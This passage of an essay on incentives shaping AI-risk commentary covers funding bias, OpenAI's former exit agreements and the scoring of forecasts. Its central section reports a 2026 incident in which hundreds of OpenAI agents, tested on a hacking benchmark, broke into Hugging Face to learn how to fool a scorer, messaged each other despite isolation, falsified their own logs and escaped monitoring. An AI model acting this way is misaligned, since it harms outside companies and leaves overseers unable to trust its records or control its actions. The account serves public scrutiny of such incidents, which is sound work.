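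Prominent people also speak more freely. After the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone, other well-known figures supported him. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, in International Business Times, reports that Hinton told the BBC the same week that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but added that nobody knows how to estimate it.

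The stigma persists in some places. Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, says executives choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. He also says many people at OpenAI haven't absorbed how much is at stake, whereas people at Anthropic understand it well. This is only one account, and he had just resigned in protest when he gave it.

When AI safety is more respectable, researchers have more reason to study its arguments, but not necessarily to test them. A student who wants a place on a safety programme may benefit more from being able to explain instrumental convergence than from spending three weeks on a paper that argues it is wrong.

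### Money and jobs on both sides

Critics say that safety researchers have an interest in high estimates of the risk, because their jobs and standing depend on other people believing in it. A few donors also pay for much of the field. Since January 2024, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has given more than $205 million to groups working on what it calls transformative AI. Transformer, which reports this figure, gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy also helped fund the survey by Grace and colleagues.

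Defenders reply that few people would choose safety research to get rich. This reply was stronger when the field was small and unpopular than it is now that AI companies employ safety researchers. In the *FAQ*, Grace says that money for surveys like hers has been easy to find, so there is little to gain by pleasing a funder. Much of the money also goes to respondents, who receive about $50 each so that people without strong opinions take part. Spending $100,000 to reduce bias would make little sense if the aim were to introduce it.

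Her reply makes deliberate distortion unlikely. But a funder can influence a field without distortion by supporting people who already share its concerns. Their estimates will be high because the funder chose people who were already worried, and would stay just as high if the money stopped. Bias can also arise without money. Transformer quotes a paper on research into AI "scheming", meaning AI that secretly works against its users. The paper warns that sincere worry can lead researchers to read too much into an AI's behaviour, especially in a close-knit community.

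The opposite charge is that AI companies pay people to think the risk is low, or at least not to look for it. The best evidence concerns publication. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications. Researchers who expected a paper to be blocked wondered why they should spend time on it, as the commentator model would predict. Another former OpenAI researcher said that claims about AI's benefits were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

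But many company employees warn about AI in public, including the 1,171 who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Company leaders may even benefit from warnings. Transformer argues that they call their products potentially catastrophic and then present themselves as the people to trust to build them safely. If that is right, working for an AI company can push risk estimates up as well as down. It might encourage an employee to say that AI in general is dangerous but that her employer's latest model is fine.

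Researchers in industry and universities gave similar answers in the surveys. On a five-point scale, Field's industry respondents agreed slightly more than academics that people overstate catastrophic risks (3.57 against 3.27), but slightly less that human-level AI is too far away to worry about (2.93 against 3.18). Only about 14 people from industry rated these statements, so these gaps could easily be due to chance. Safety researchers disagreed with both statements much more than either group did (1.57 and 1.86). In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers in industry and in universities both gave a median extinction risk of at least 5 per cent.

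This is weak evidence against the idea that an industry salary makes researchers dismiss the risk. One reason is that "industry" includes people at firms that neither gain nor lose from public fear of advanced AI. Researchers at the leading AI companies have the most money at stake, and the 2024 AI Impacts survey probably includes too few of them, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts samples from.

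Incentive arguments are also too easy to make. Whatever the two groups believed, someone could say that safety researchers need the risk to be high and engineers need it to be low. Some people have suspected Open Philanthropy's staff of predicting advanced AI too late in order to seem respectable, which is the opposite of the usual charge. Showing that an incentive matters would require finding people whose views changed because of it.

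### How to tell incentives from sincere disagreement

A better study could start by choosing a few hundred conference authors at random and paying them enough that most take part, including those who find the subject tiresome. When Bostrom and Müller (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013, their invitation sensibly asked people to reply "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise futile or misguided, but it relied on goodwill.

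They should also test what participants know. They could ask each participant to write the best case for the view she rejects, and have people who hold that view grade it without knowing who wrote it. An expert who has never heard the phrase "instrumental convergence" could still do well if she understood why an AI with almost any goal might resist being turned off.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people at a Harvard event rated the probability of an AI catastrophe before and after a discussion that included counterarguments. They also said how much they had already heard about the subject, so it is possible to check whether newcomers change their minds more than people who know the arguments. But the audience chose to attend, and an hour or so of discussion is much less than an investigation.

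An experiment could go further by paying half the participants, chosen at random, to study the arguments on both sides for three weeks, while the others answered the same questions without the extra study. If studying moved people by half a standard deviation, or about 0.6 points on Field's scale, the researchers would need about 64 people in each group, compared with Field's 22 or so per passage, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

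At the end, the researchers would tell a random half of each group that their answers would appear under their names, and promise the rest anonymity. If people who had studied the arguments gave different anonymous answers from those who hadn't, unfamiliarity would explain part of the disagreement. If named answers differed from anonymous ones, reputation would be affecting what people say. If people who had studied the arguments still disagreed when anonymous, much of their disagreement would probably be sincere.

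Sincere views can have financial causes too, because people may come to believe what suits their employer or funder. Researchers couldn't detect this by making answers anonymous, but they might by studying grant decisions. Suppose a funder ranks 200 applicants and supports the top 100. The applicants just above and below the cutoff should be similar, except that only some got the money. If their estimates of AI risk were the same before the decision and the winners' estimates rose afterwards, the grant probably had an effect. The winners would also have had more time to read about AI risk, so the researchers would have to give some unsuccessful applicants paid time to do the same reading.

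## Two investigations of OpenAI, in 2024 and 2026

The arguments about AI risk are public, but outsiders need help from people at an AI company to learn what happens there. In May 2024, former OpenAI employees gave the journalist Kelsey Piper documents that the company wanted to keep secret, and she used them to answer her main question within days. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI invited three researchers to study how its AI agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face. The researchers took four weeks, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

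### The exit agreements

When several important employees left OpenAI in May 2024, outsiders didn't know why they said so little about it. On 17 May, Piper (2024) explained in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that OpenAI had departing staff sign an agreement never to criticise the company or tell anyone that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Piper wrote that this equity was likely worth millions of dollars, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog.

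The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the company was changing its exit documents. He apologised and said he hadn't known about the threat to people's equity, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. On 22 May, Piper published leaked papers in Vox. One, signed by two senior OpenAI staff, gave a departing employee 60 days to sign or lose her equity. The chief operating officer had signed the secret agreement. Altman had signed the founding papers, dated 10 April 2023, of the company that handles OpenAI's equity. Those papers gave OpenAI almost unlimited power to take equity back from former employees or stop them from selling it.

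OpenAI dropped the terms. In June, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that the company was removing some of the harsher language from its agreements.

The documents settled the matter quickly because reading them was enough to tell whether they banned criticism, so nobody had to decide whether the former employees were trustworthy. In the commentator model, once Piper had read the agreement, the chance that she was wrong was close to zero. The chance of being checked was close to one, because OpenAI knew what was in its own contracts and could have exposed a forgery at once. The documents settled less about what Altman knew, since a person can sign a document without reading it.

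Piper could investigate without testing a model or understanding how one works, but she needed people who would hand over the documents. Those people took a greater risk than she did. Business Insider notes that Vox also relied on unnamed former employees.

### Why the best-informed people were silent

Suppose a former employee already knows about a safety problem, so she has nothing left to investigate. She would gain 4 points for being right in public, but her equity is worth 100 points to her, and she sees a one-in-ten chance that OpenAI would take it. Speaking is then worth 4 − 10 = −6 points, so she says nothing. A threat can work even if nobody carries it out. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but in this example the threat silences her as long as she thinks the chance is above 4 per cent.

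If a correct guess earns 4 points and a wrong one loses 1, an outsider who guesses by coin toss still expects to gain 1.5 points by speaking. The public therefore hears from people who know little rather than those who know most. Piper thought this had happened after the resignations. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her as writing that people speculated because no former employee was talking.

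The exit agreements penalized true criticism as heavily as false criticism, unlike the usual penalty for being wrong, so checking the facts did not protect a critic. Because the agreements were secret, outsiders could mistake a former employee's silence for satisfaction.

Some restrictions remained after OpenAI dropped these terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left without signing, helped organise an open letter by AI company employees in June 2024. Platformer warned readers not to expect dramatic allegations. His only specific complaint in the press was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. The letter suggested that there was so little detail because other agreements still prevented employees from saying more.

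### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it didn't know who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). It had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems.

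Hugging Face could study its own side of the attack, and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Those events recorded what the agents had done. The best evidence of why was the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, which OpenAI had.

OpenAI ran its own investigation with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. It also asked two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to conduct a separate one. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents their findings and was published on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

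The three had agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July. OpenAI set the period they could study, 26 June to 13 July, and the agreement limited them to seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what the agents did and why, and whether they worked together or hid their actions. The terms excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, the quality of the company's response and how training had led to the behaviour.

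METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave the investigators free use of its models, which would normally have cost about $400,000, and nine of its researchers spoke to them in some depth. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. After OpenAI gave feedback, the investigators made corrections and changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise in the report.

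### What each extra visit revealed

OpenAI first planned a two-day visit. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and received about 200 more during the visit. They told OpenAI they couldn't draw confident conclusions. On 3 August, they asked for a broader set but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps, and OpenAI accepted the offer.

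During a second visit, they took 15 messages that agents had sent each other about the attack and searched their transcripts for the agents that had written them, but found only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back again and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time, they could trace 93 of 100 messages to the exact point where an agent had written them.

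The investigators learned only on this third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own records. At least 96 of the final 1,300 or so transcripts contained false entries, though all the false entries they found were small tests. A report written after the second visit would have missed this. The investigators could make their conclusions more reliable only with more evidence from OpenAI, because studying the first 285 transcripts for longer wouldn't have shown them what was in the missing ones.

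Three people spent six days at OpenAI, a total of 18 working days, plus the time they spent writing elsewhere. Many university departments could have spared that much staff time, and a well-funded one might have paid for the computing. But no department could have obtained the transcripts unless OpenAI had agreed to share them, so access was the main obstacle for an outside investigator.

### Early comments and later findings

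Commentators explained the attack long before anyone outside OpenAI had read the transcripts. The table compares early accounts in Common Dreams, KQED, Fortune (2026) and the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) with what Wijk and colleagues found.

| Date | Reported by | Early account | Later finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| First days | Common Dreams | Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy, said the model "wanted to do well on an exam" | Broadly right |
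| Week of 21 July | KQED, citing Bloomberg | Three models took part | All or nearly all the agents were copies of two models |
| 29 July | Fortune | The agents wanted test answers and may not have seen this as cheating | They mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, and often wrote that the attack was outside their task |
| Before 26 August | Washington Examiner | One or two agents attacked | About 700 did |

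The most important mistake was about the agents' motive. Within hours of first contacting each other, the agents had found a way to produce the answer to any task. But many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, and the agents' reasoning indicates that they expected an automatic scorer to reject answers they got by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how to fool that scorer. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to get around. A company that believed the first explanation might guard test answers more closely, but that would not have removed this motive.

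People who repeated that explanation weren't necessarily careless. The Decoder attributed it to OpenAI, which had far better evidence than anyone outside the company. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later softened its own wording about the answers. He argues that such changes aren't failures if companies date them, so readers can see what each company knew at the time.

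Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood Research, also commented early. By 24 July, before he joined the investigation, he had posted 13 points for OpenAI to look into, including whether the models had colluded (Fortune, 2026). Later events couldn't prove these questions wrong, and readers could use them to see what evidence to ask for. A month later, he and his colleagues reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had kept the agents apart and hadn't meant them to communicate. OpenAI had already disclosed on 5 August that the agents were cooperating, so the investigators mainly showed how many took part and why.

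Their work didn't settle other early disputes. On 25 July, Fortune (2026) reported on whether the break-in had crossed a danger threshold in OpenAI's own safety framework. One expert thought the framework's vague wording left room for argument. The investigation's terms didn't cover this question.

These are only a few remarks that journalists chose to quote, so they can't show how often early commentators guessed or how often the guesses were wrong. They suggest that audiences may check claims only roughly. Someone who remembers that "AI agents hacked a company to cheat on a test" would count nearly all the early comments as correct. A commentator who waited for the transcripts would have got the motive right, but might have earned little extra credit for it.

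### What the investigators could not establish

The final transcripts contained just over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on their main message board. The investigators couldn't rule out that other models had played a small part, or that some agents had falsified their records too well for anyone to notice. They don't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July. They also couldn't run experiments on the internal research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

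The analysis was also open to doubt because most transcripts were too long for the investigators to read in full, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that the other 5 per cent of the agents used. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. Wijk and colleagues found no instance of it lying to them but aren't confident that they would have noticed. A second team could repeat the analysis with another company's model, but that team would also need to get the transcripts from OpenAI.

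### The price of goodwill

METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and Wijk and colleagues are unusually open about how this affected their report. They write that they knew the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. This influenced some of their judgement calls while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

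Suppose an investigator values future access at 10 points, and a critical paragraph would lower her chance of getting it from 90 to 70 per cent. Publishing the paragraph then loses her 2 points, even if every word is true. If it would gain her only 1 point with readers, she leaves it out. She may do so for the public's sake, because without access she can't tell them about the next incident. But readers can't easily correct for the omission, since they never see the paragraph.

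OpenAI had a great deal of control over the investigation, and some critics said that nobody should call it independent. But that control is a poor reason to ignore the findings. The report contains plenty that embarrasses OpenAI, and the investigators set out what they couldn't examine. OpenAI also kept inviting them back when their evidence was incomplete, which a company that only wanted good publicity might not have done.

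The limits matter more for questions outside the investigation, such as whether OpenAI should have stopped the agents sooner. On those, the public depends largely on OpenAI's own account, which wasn't flattering. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company reported that it had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI's technical report has a section on agents communicating in unexpected ways in May, two months before the attack. But Forlini notes that it omits the exact instructions the agents received, which Wijk and colleagues describe only in general terms. No law required OpenAI to publish as much as it did, as Platformer notes, so it could decide what to include.

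### Making access less of a favour

Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, want a federal body that could investigate serious AI incidents and compel companies to provide documents and testimony. They say no government agency now has both the authority and the expertise to do this. As far as they know, everyone who examined the break-in did so with OpenAI's consent. Investigators with such powers would have less reason to keep a company's goodwill. The body would still need people who can interpret a thousand transcripts, and Arnold and Llerena suggest it work with groups such as METR.

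In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, though both pledges are voluntary. Embedded evaluators could save a lot of time. Wijk and colleagues reached their agreement with OpenAI 16 days after the attack ended and didn't have nearly complete evidence until mid-August. An evaluator already inside the company might have had the records within days, and might have asked questions about the agents' behaviour in May.

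But an embedded evaluator may have more to lose than a visitor if the company can end her work at any time. The pledges will do more to encourage honest reporting if companies appoint evaluators for fixed terms and let them publish without approval, except for a narrow set of secrets. In the earlier example, if the investigator's access were guaranteed, she would no longer lose 2 points for publishing the critical paragraph, so she would publish it for the 1 point of credit.

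Illinois will require audits starting in 2028. Companies can't refuse a legally required audit, so auditors won't need a developer's approval to get access. But if a developer chooses and pays its own auditor, whether it hires that auditor again can depend on the findings. A regulator could prevent this by assigning auditors and paying them from a fund to which all developers contribute. Scheduled audits are also poorly suited to sudden incidents. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days, and an auditor who arrived months later would have had to rely on whatever records the company had kept.

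Whistleblower protection helps people who already have the information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models to silence or punish certain employees who report serious dangers. It covers staff whose job is to assess or manage safety risks when they report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people with responsibility inside the company. It doesn't give the same protection to an employee who takes documents to a journalist, as Piper's sources did. The law can therefore help officials learn about a problem without informing the public.

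Such protection also works only if someone inside the company knows something is wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the tests, so they had nothing to report during the attack. Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that had thought of alerting a human, but none did.

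## Scoring forecasts of AI progress and risk

Few people who comment on AI safety have a public record of how often they were right. Forecasting researchers create such records by asking experts for probabilities and comparing them with what happens. A record gives experts a reason to investigate only if investigating improves the record and audiences care about it.

### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock scored forecasts by political and economic experts for almost 20 years and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Collins explains in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that Tetlock gave each expert three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and asked how likely each one was. The experts typically had a doctorate and about 12 years of experience.

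*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that 284 experts made about 29,000 predictions. Other sources, including Begley's *Why Pundits Get Things Wrong*, put the number at 82,361. The larger figure probably counts the three probabilities in each answer separately, since a third of it is about 27,500.

On average, the experts were barely more accurate than someone who gives all three outcomes the same probability. Simple rules that predicted the recent past would continue were more accurate than the experts. The experts did easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, and experts who drew on many ideas beat those who applied one big idea to everything.

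Better-known experts were no more accurate than others and may have been less so. Begley reports that the more the media celebrated a pundit, the less accurate the pundit was. Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues summarise the same book more cautiously in *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?*, saying that popularity increased experts' confidence but not their accuracy. In Menand's *Everybody's an Expert*, Tetlock says that experts in demand were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues.

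Fame may make people overconfident, but the media may also choose people who are already overconfident. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that diffidence is the wrong strategy for an expert who wants media attention.

The study can't show whether scoring experts' forecasts makes them work harder. Tetlock had to promise the experts anonymity before they would take part, so their answers couldn't affect their reputations. Collins suspects that they gave many of those answers without much thought.

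Tetlock's results also suggest that working harder might not have helped the experts much. In *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Cato Unbound, 2011), he and the journalist Dan Gardner argue that in politics and economics, knowing more than an attentive newspaper reader adds very little to accuracy. If three weeks of study barely change an expert's error rate, even a large reward for accuracy won't make her study. Testing an AI model may be different, since it can produce evidence that no newspaper reader has.

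### How much a score rewards knowledge

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives 90 per cent to an event that happens scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01. If the event doesn't happen, she scores 0.81. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) uses this rule because it is "proper", which means forecasters do best by giving their honest estimates.

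One can work out exactly how much the Brier score rewards investigation. Suppose that an event's true probability is p and a forecaster says f. Her expected score is

p·(1 − f)² + (1 − p)·f² = p·(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term on the right comes from chance, and even a forecaster who knows p can't avoid it. The second term is her loss from not knowing p.

Suppose that p differs from case to case, and that a forecaster who doesn't investigate knows only its average, p̄. Her best forecast is p̄ every time, so her average loss from ignorance is the average of (p̄ − p)². This is the definition of the variance of p. A forecaster who investigates and learns p each time has no such loss, so

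expected gain from investigating = Var(p)

If half of AI models have no chance of causing a disaster and half have a 2 per cent chance, a forecaster who gives the average, 1 per cent, for every model is off by 0.01 each time. Investigating would improve her score by only 0.0001 on average. If half of models instead have a 20 per cent chance of failing some test and half have an 80 per cent chance, the average is 50 per cent and she is off by 0.3 each time. Investigating would then improve her score by 0.09, or 900 times as much.

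Let K be the number of points of reputation that a commentator gains when her score improves by 1. In the terms of the commentator model, investigating is worthwhile when

y·r·K·Var(p) > c_I

With a full audience, an investigation cost of 0.5 and forecasts that are certain to be checked, K must exceed about 5.6 for experts to investigate the test and about 5,000 for them to investigate the disaster. Ordinary scoring therefore gives experts almost no reason to investigate rare catastrophes.

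The public may have a very good reason to want that investigation. Suppose a disaster would do $1 billion of damage and a $10 million precaution would prevent it. If society doesn't know which models are dangerous, it loses an average of $10 million per model, whether it always takes the precaution or never does. If an investigator identifies the dangerous half, society can take the precaution for only those models and save an average of $5 million per model, but her score improves by only 0.0001.

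She may not even look better than a colleague who did no work and always said 1 per cent. Among 100 such models, 50 have a 2 per cent chance of disaster, and there is a 36 per cent chance that no disaster happens. In that case her scores add up to 0.02 and his to 0.01, and his lower total makes him look like the better forecaster.

### Making rare disasters count

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues recommend a different rule, the logarithmic score, for forecasts of cataclysms. A forecaster who gives an event probability f scores −ln(f) if it happens and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, so giving a tiny probability to something that happens leads to a very bad score. Under this rule, investigating improves the average score by about 0.007 in the disaster example and 0.19 in the test example. The gain is still 28 times as large in the test example, but that is a much smaller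 gap than 900 times.

Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives a probability of 0 per cent to even one event that happens gets an infinitely bad score. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues avoided this by treating every zero as 1 per cent. Their forecasters could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65 per cent of the answers were zero. An expert who knows that one risk is 0 per cent and another is 2 per cent can't express that difference on such a scale.

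A sponsor could also multiply Brier score rewards by the stakes, since forecasters would still do best by being honest. But with a multiplier of 5,000, a forecaster who correctly gave a disaster a 2 per cent chance would lose about 4,800 points if it happened. Risk-averse forecasters might refuse to take part.

Organisers of forecasting tournaments tend to avoid questions about rare events. For the US intelligence community's tournament from 2011 to 2015, the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable probability lay between 10 and 90 per cent, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. This is a sensible way to find good forecasters quickly, but it leaves out most of the catastrophes that AI researchers worry about.

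Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won that tournament. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues report that training and teamwork each improved accuracy by about 10 per cent, and that better statistical methods of combining forecasts added another 35 per cent. They also found little overconfidence, perhaps because a tournament penalises it. These results show that forecasters can improve under scoring, but not how much of the improvement came from the scoring itself, because the tournament scored everyone being compared.

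### The 2022 tournament on extinction risk

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, applied these methods to human extinction. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions, spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. The organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for giving reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

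The organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would produce a shared estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the groups did not converge. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, the median expert gave AI a 3 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 per cent, and months of argument changed their estimates very little.

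Scoring gave the two groups little reason to settle their dispute. If one group's estimate is exactly right, the other group's error raises its expected Brier score by only about 0.0007. The question also won't resolve until 2100.

The short-term questions have been more useful. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute compared answers to 38 of the 172 questions with what had happened by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probabilities they assigned in 2022 to the results that AI systems later achieved.

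| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, the experts gave these outcomes about two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did. This may be because they knew more about AI, but they may also have expected faster change in everything, a habit that looks like insight when one is forecasting AI. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts did so by more. For 2024, the median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram and the median superforecaster expected $4.50,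 but it actually cost $7.50.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were far more accurate than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. On questions like these, a commentator can get a respectable score by extending past trends and has little to gain from studying the subject.

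These forecasts date from before ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to what the same people believe now. But in 2026, the institute said the median expert on its newer panel still appears to underestimate AI progress. Readers can correct for an error that stays in the same direction, but only because the forecasts were scored.

### Commentators who grade themselves

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI without signing its exit agreement, published the scenario *AI 2027* with four colleagues in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI systems might take over AI research and become far more capable than people. He and his colleagues graded their own forecasts in February 2026 and updated the grades in July.

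People who grade themselves can be lenient, and they decide which sentences count as forecasts. But the scenario is public and has a date, so a critic who distrusts the grades can produce her own. In the commentator model's terms, Kokotajlo and his colleagues raised their own chance of being checked, and they did so while the early forecasts were still recent, when a bad grade could most damage the credibility of the later ones.

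The grading's effect on their standing is much harder to determine. Many people know *AI 2027* for its account of how AI could destroy humanity, which grades for the first year or so can't confirm or refute. Readers who find that ending absurd can still dismiss it after accepting that the early forecasts were good, and admirers can say that a missed date only means the events will happen later. The group's willingness to publish grades may also impress readers more than the grades themselves. Separating these effects would require comparing how often journalists and officials consulted the group before and after the grading, and doing the same for similar forecasters who never graded themselves.

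### What bad forecasts cost

In the condition for investigating, K depends on how much audiences care about accuracy, and there are signs that they care little. In *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (Cato Unbound, 2011), the economist Robin Hanson writes that a reporter told him about a large Washington-area media company that had abandoned a project to collect pundits' records, supposedly because readers weren't interested. Hanson had a similar experience himself when he offered companies a cheap way to get better forecasts from their own employees. They usually believed that it worked but turned it down.

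He suggests that people want other things from experts. Readers enjoy clever commentary and like to associate with impressive people. Managers may prefer a confident forecast that keeps a team working over an accurate one that discourages it. Gardner and Tetlock describe how the economist Kenneth Arrow found during the Second World War that the army's month-long weather forecasts were worthless. When he warned his superiors, they replied that the commanding general knew this but needed the forecasts for planning.

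Donaldson and colleagues checked predictions that prominent American columnists, politicians and television guests made in the 16 months around the 2008 election. Some, such as the columnist Paul Krugman, did better than a coin toss, while others, including Senator Lindsey Graham and the columnist Cal Thomas, were often wrong. All of them were prominent, so frequent mistakes evidently don't prevent a successful career. But the sample would have left out anyone who had already lost a column because of bad predictions, so the study can't show that mistakes do no harm. Voters re-elected Graham in 2014 and 2020, presumably for reasons other than his forecasting.

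In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still needed radiologists five years later, but Hinton is among the most quoted people in the field and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. His standing rests on his research, so one bad forecast gave people little reason to doubt his ability. The same mistake might have done more harm to the reputation of a commentator known only for forecasts.

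The superforecasters made a large mistake in the other direction when they gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. But the institute's summary gives results by group, so readers can't hold any individual responsible. These cases suggest that the penalty for being wrong, c_w, can be small for someone who is respected for other reasons, though they are too few to show that a bad miss never harms a commentator on AI.

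Experts can also explain away their mistakes. *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the first chapter of Tetlock's book, describes how supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq responded when nobody found weapons of mass destruction. Some said the weapons would still turn up, and others said it had been prudent to overestimate the threat. The second defence can be reasonable, and people who warn about AI will need it if they prepare for a disaster that doesn't come. But Collins reports that when Tetlock adjusted his scoring to allow for such defences, the less accurate group was still less accurate.

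### Avoiding claims that anyone can score

An expert who is already respected does better without a forecasting record if it can only harm her. Tetlock promised anonymity to the experts in his main study. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report that he also promised it to those who made long-range forecasts, to ease their fears of professional embarrassment.

An expert who speaks under her own name can protect herself by being vague. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues note that "might happen" can mean anything from 10 to 90 per cent. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) used 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to study the value of precise probabilities. They observe that scholars, practitioners and pundits often prefer to leave their uncertainty vague.

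Other experts may agree to be scored but choose easy questions. Someone who knows nothing about individual AI models, and says 1 per cent for every rare disaster in the earlier example, has an expected Brier score of about 0.01. Someone who knows whether each model has a 20 or 80 per cent chance of failing a test has an expected score of 0.16. The ignorant forecaster seems far better because her questions are easier. Audiences should therefore compare only people who answered the same questions.

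Hanson would like it to be shameful for anyone who disagrees in public, including experts, to refuse a clear bet on the question. He points out that in some countries people arrive on time because others notice and think less of those who are late, while in other countries, where clocks work just as well, nobody minds.

If audiences took that view, refusing would become harder for everyone. The most accurate experts would accept, audiences would then think less of those who refused, and the next most accurate would accept to avoid being grouped with the rest. This depends on audiences noticing who refused, which newspaper readers usually don't. But an editor, a grant-maker or a parliamentary committee could start the process by asking every candidate for forecasts on the same ten questions about AI and taking the scores into account the next year.

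Stronger pressure might also drive away people who are good at something other than forecasting. In his interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock said that political experts are very good at asking insightful questions and imagining possible futures, though not at forecasting. An AI researcher who discovers a new way for models to deceive their developers has done valuable work even if she can't say when it will matter.

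### Short-term records and long-term risks

Even a perfect record on short-term questions may be little help in judging a forecaster's estimate of extinction risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the rest, so a reader can't use their records to decide whether 3 per cent or 0.38 per cent is closer to the truth.

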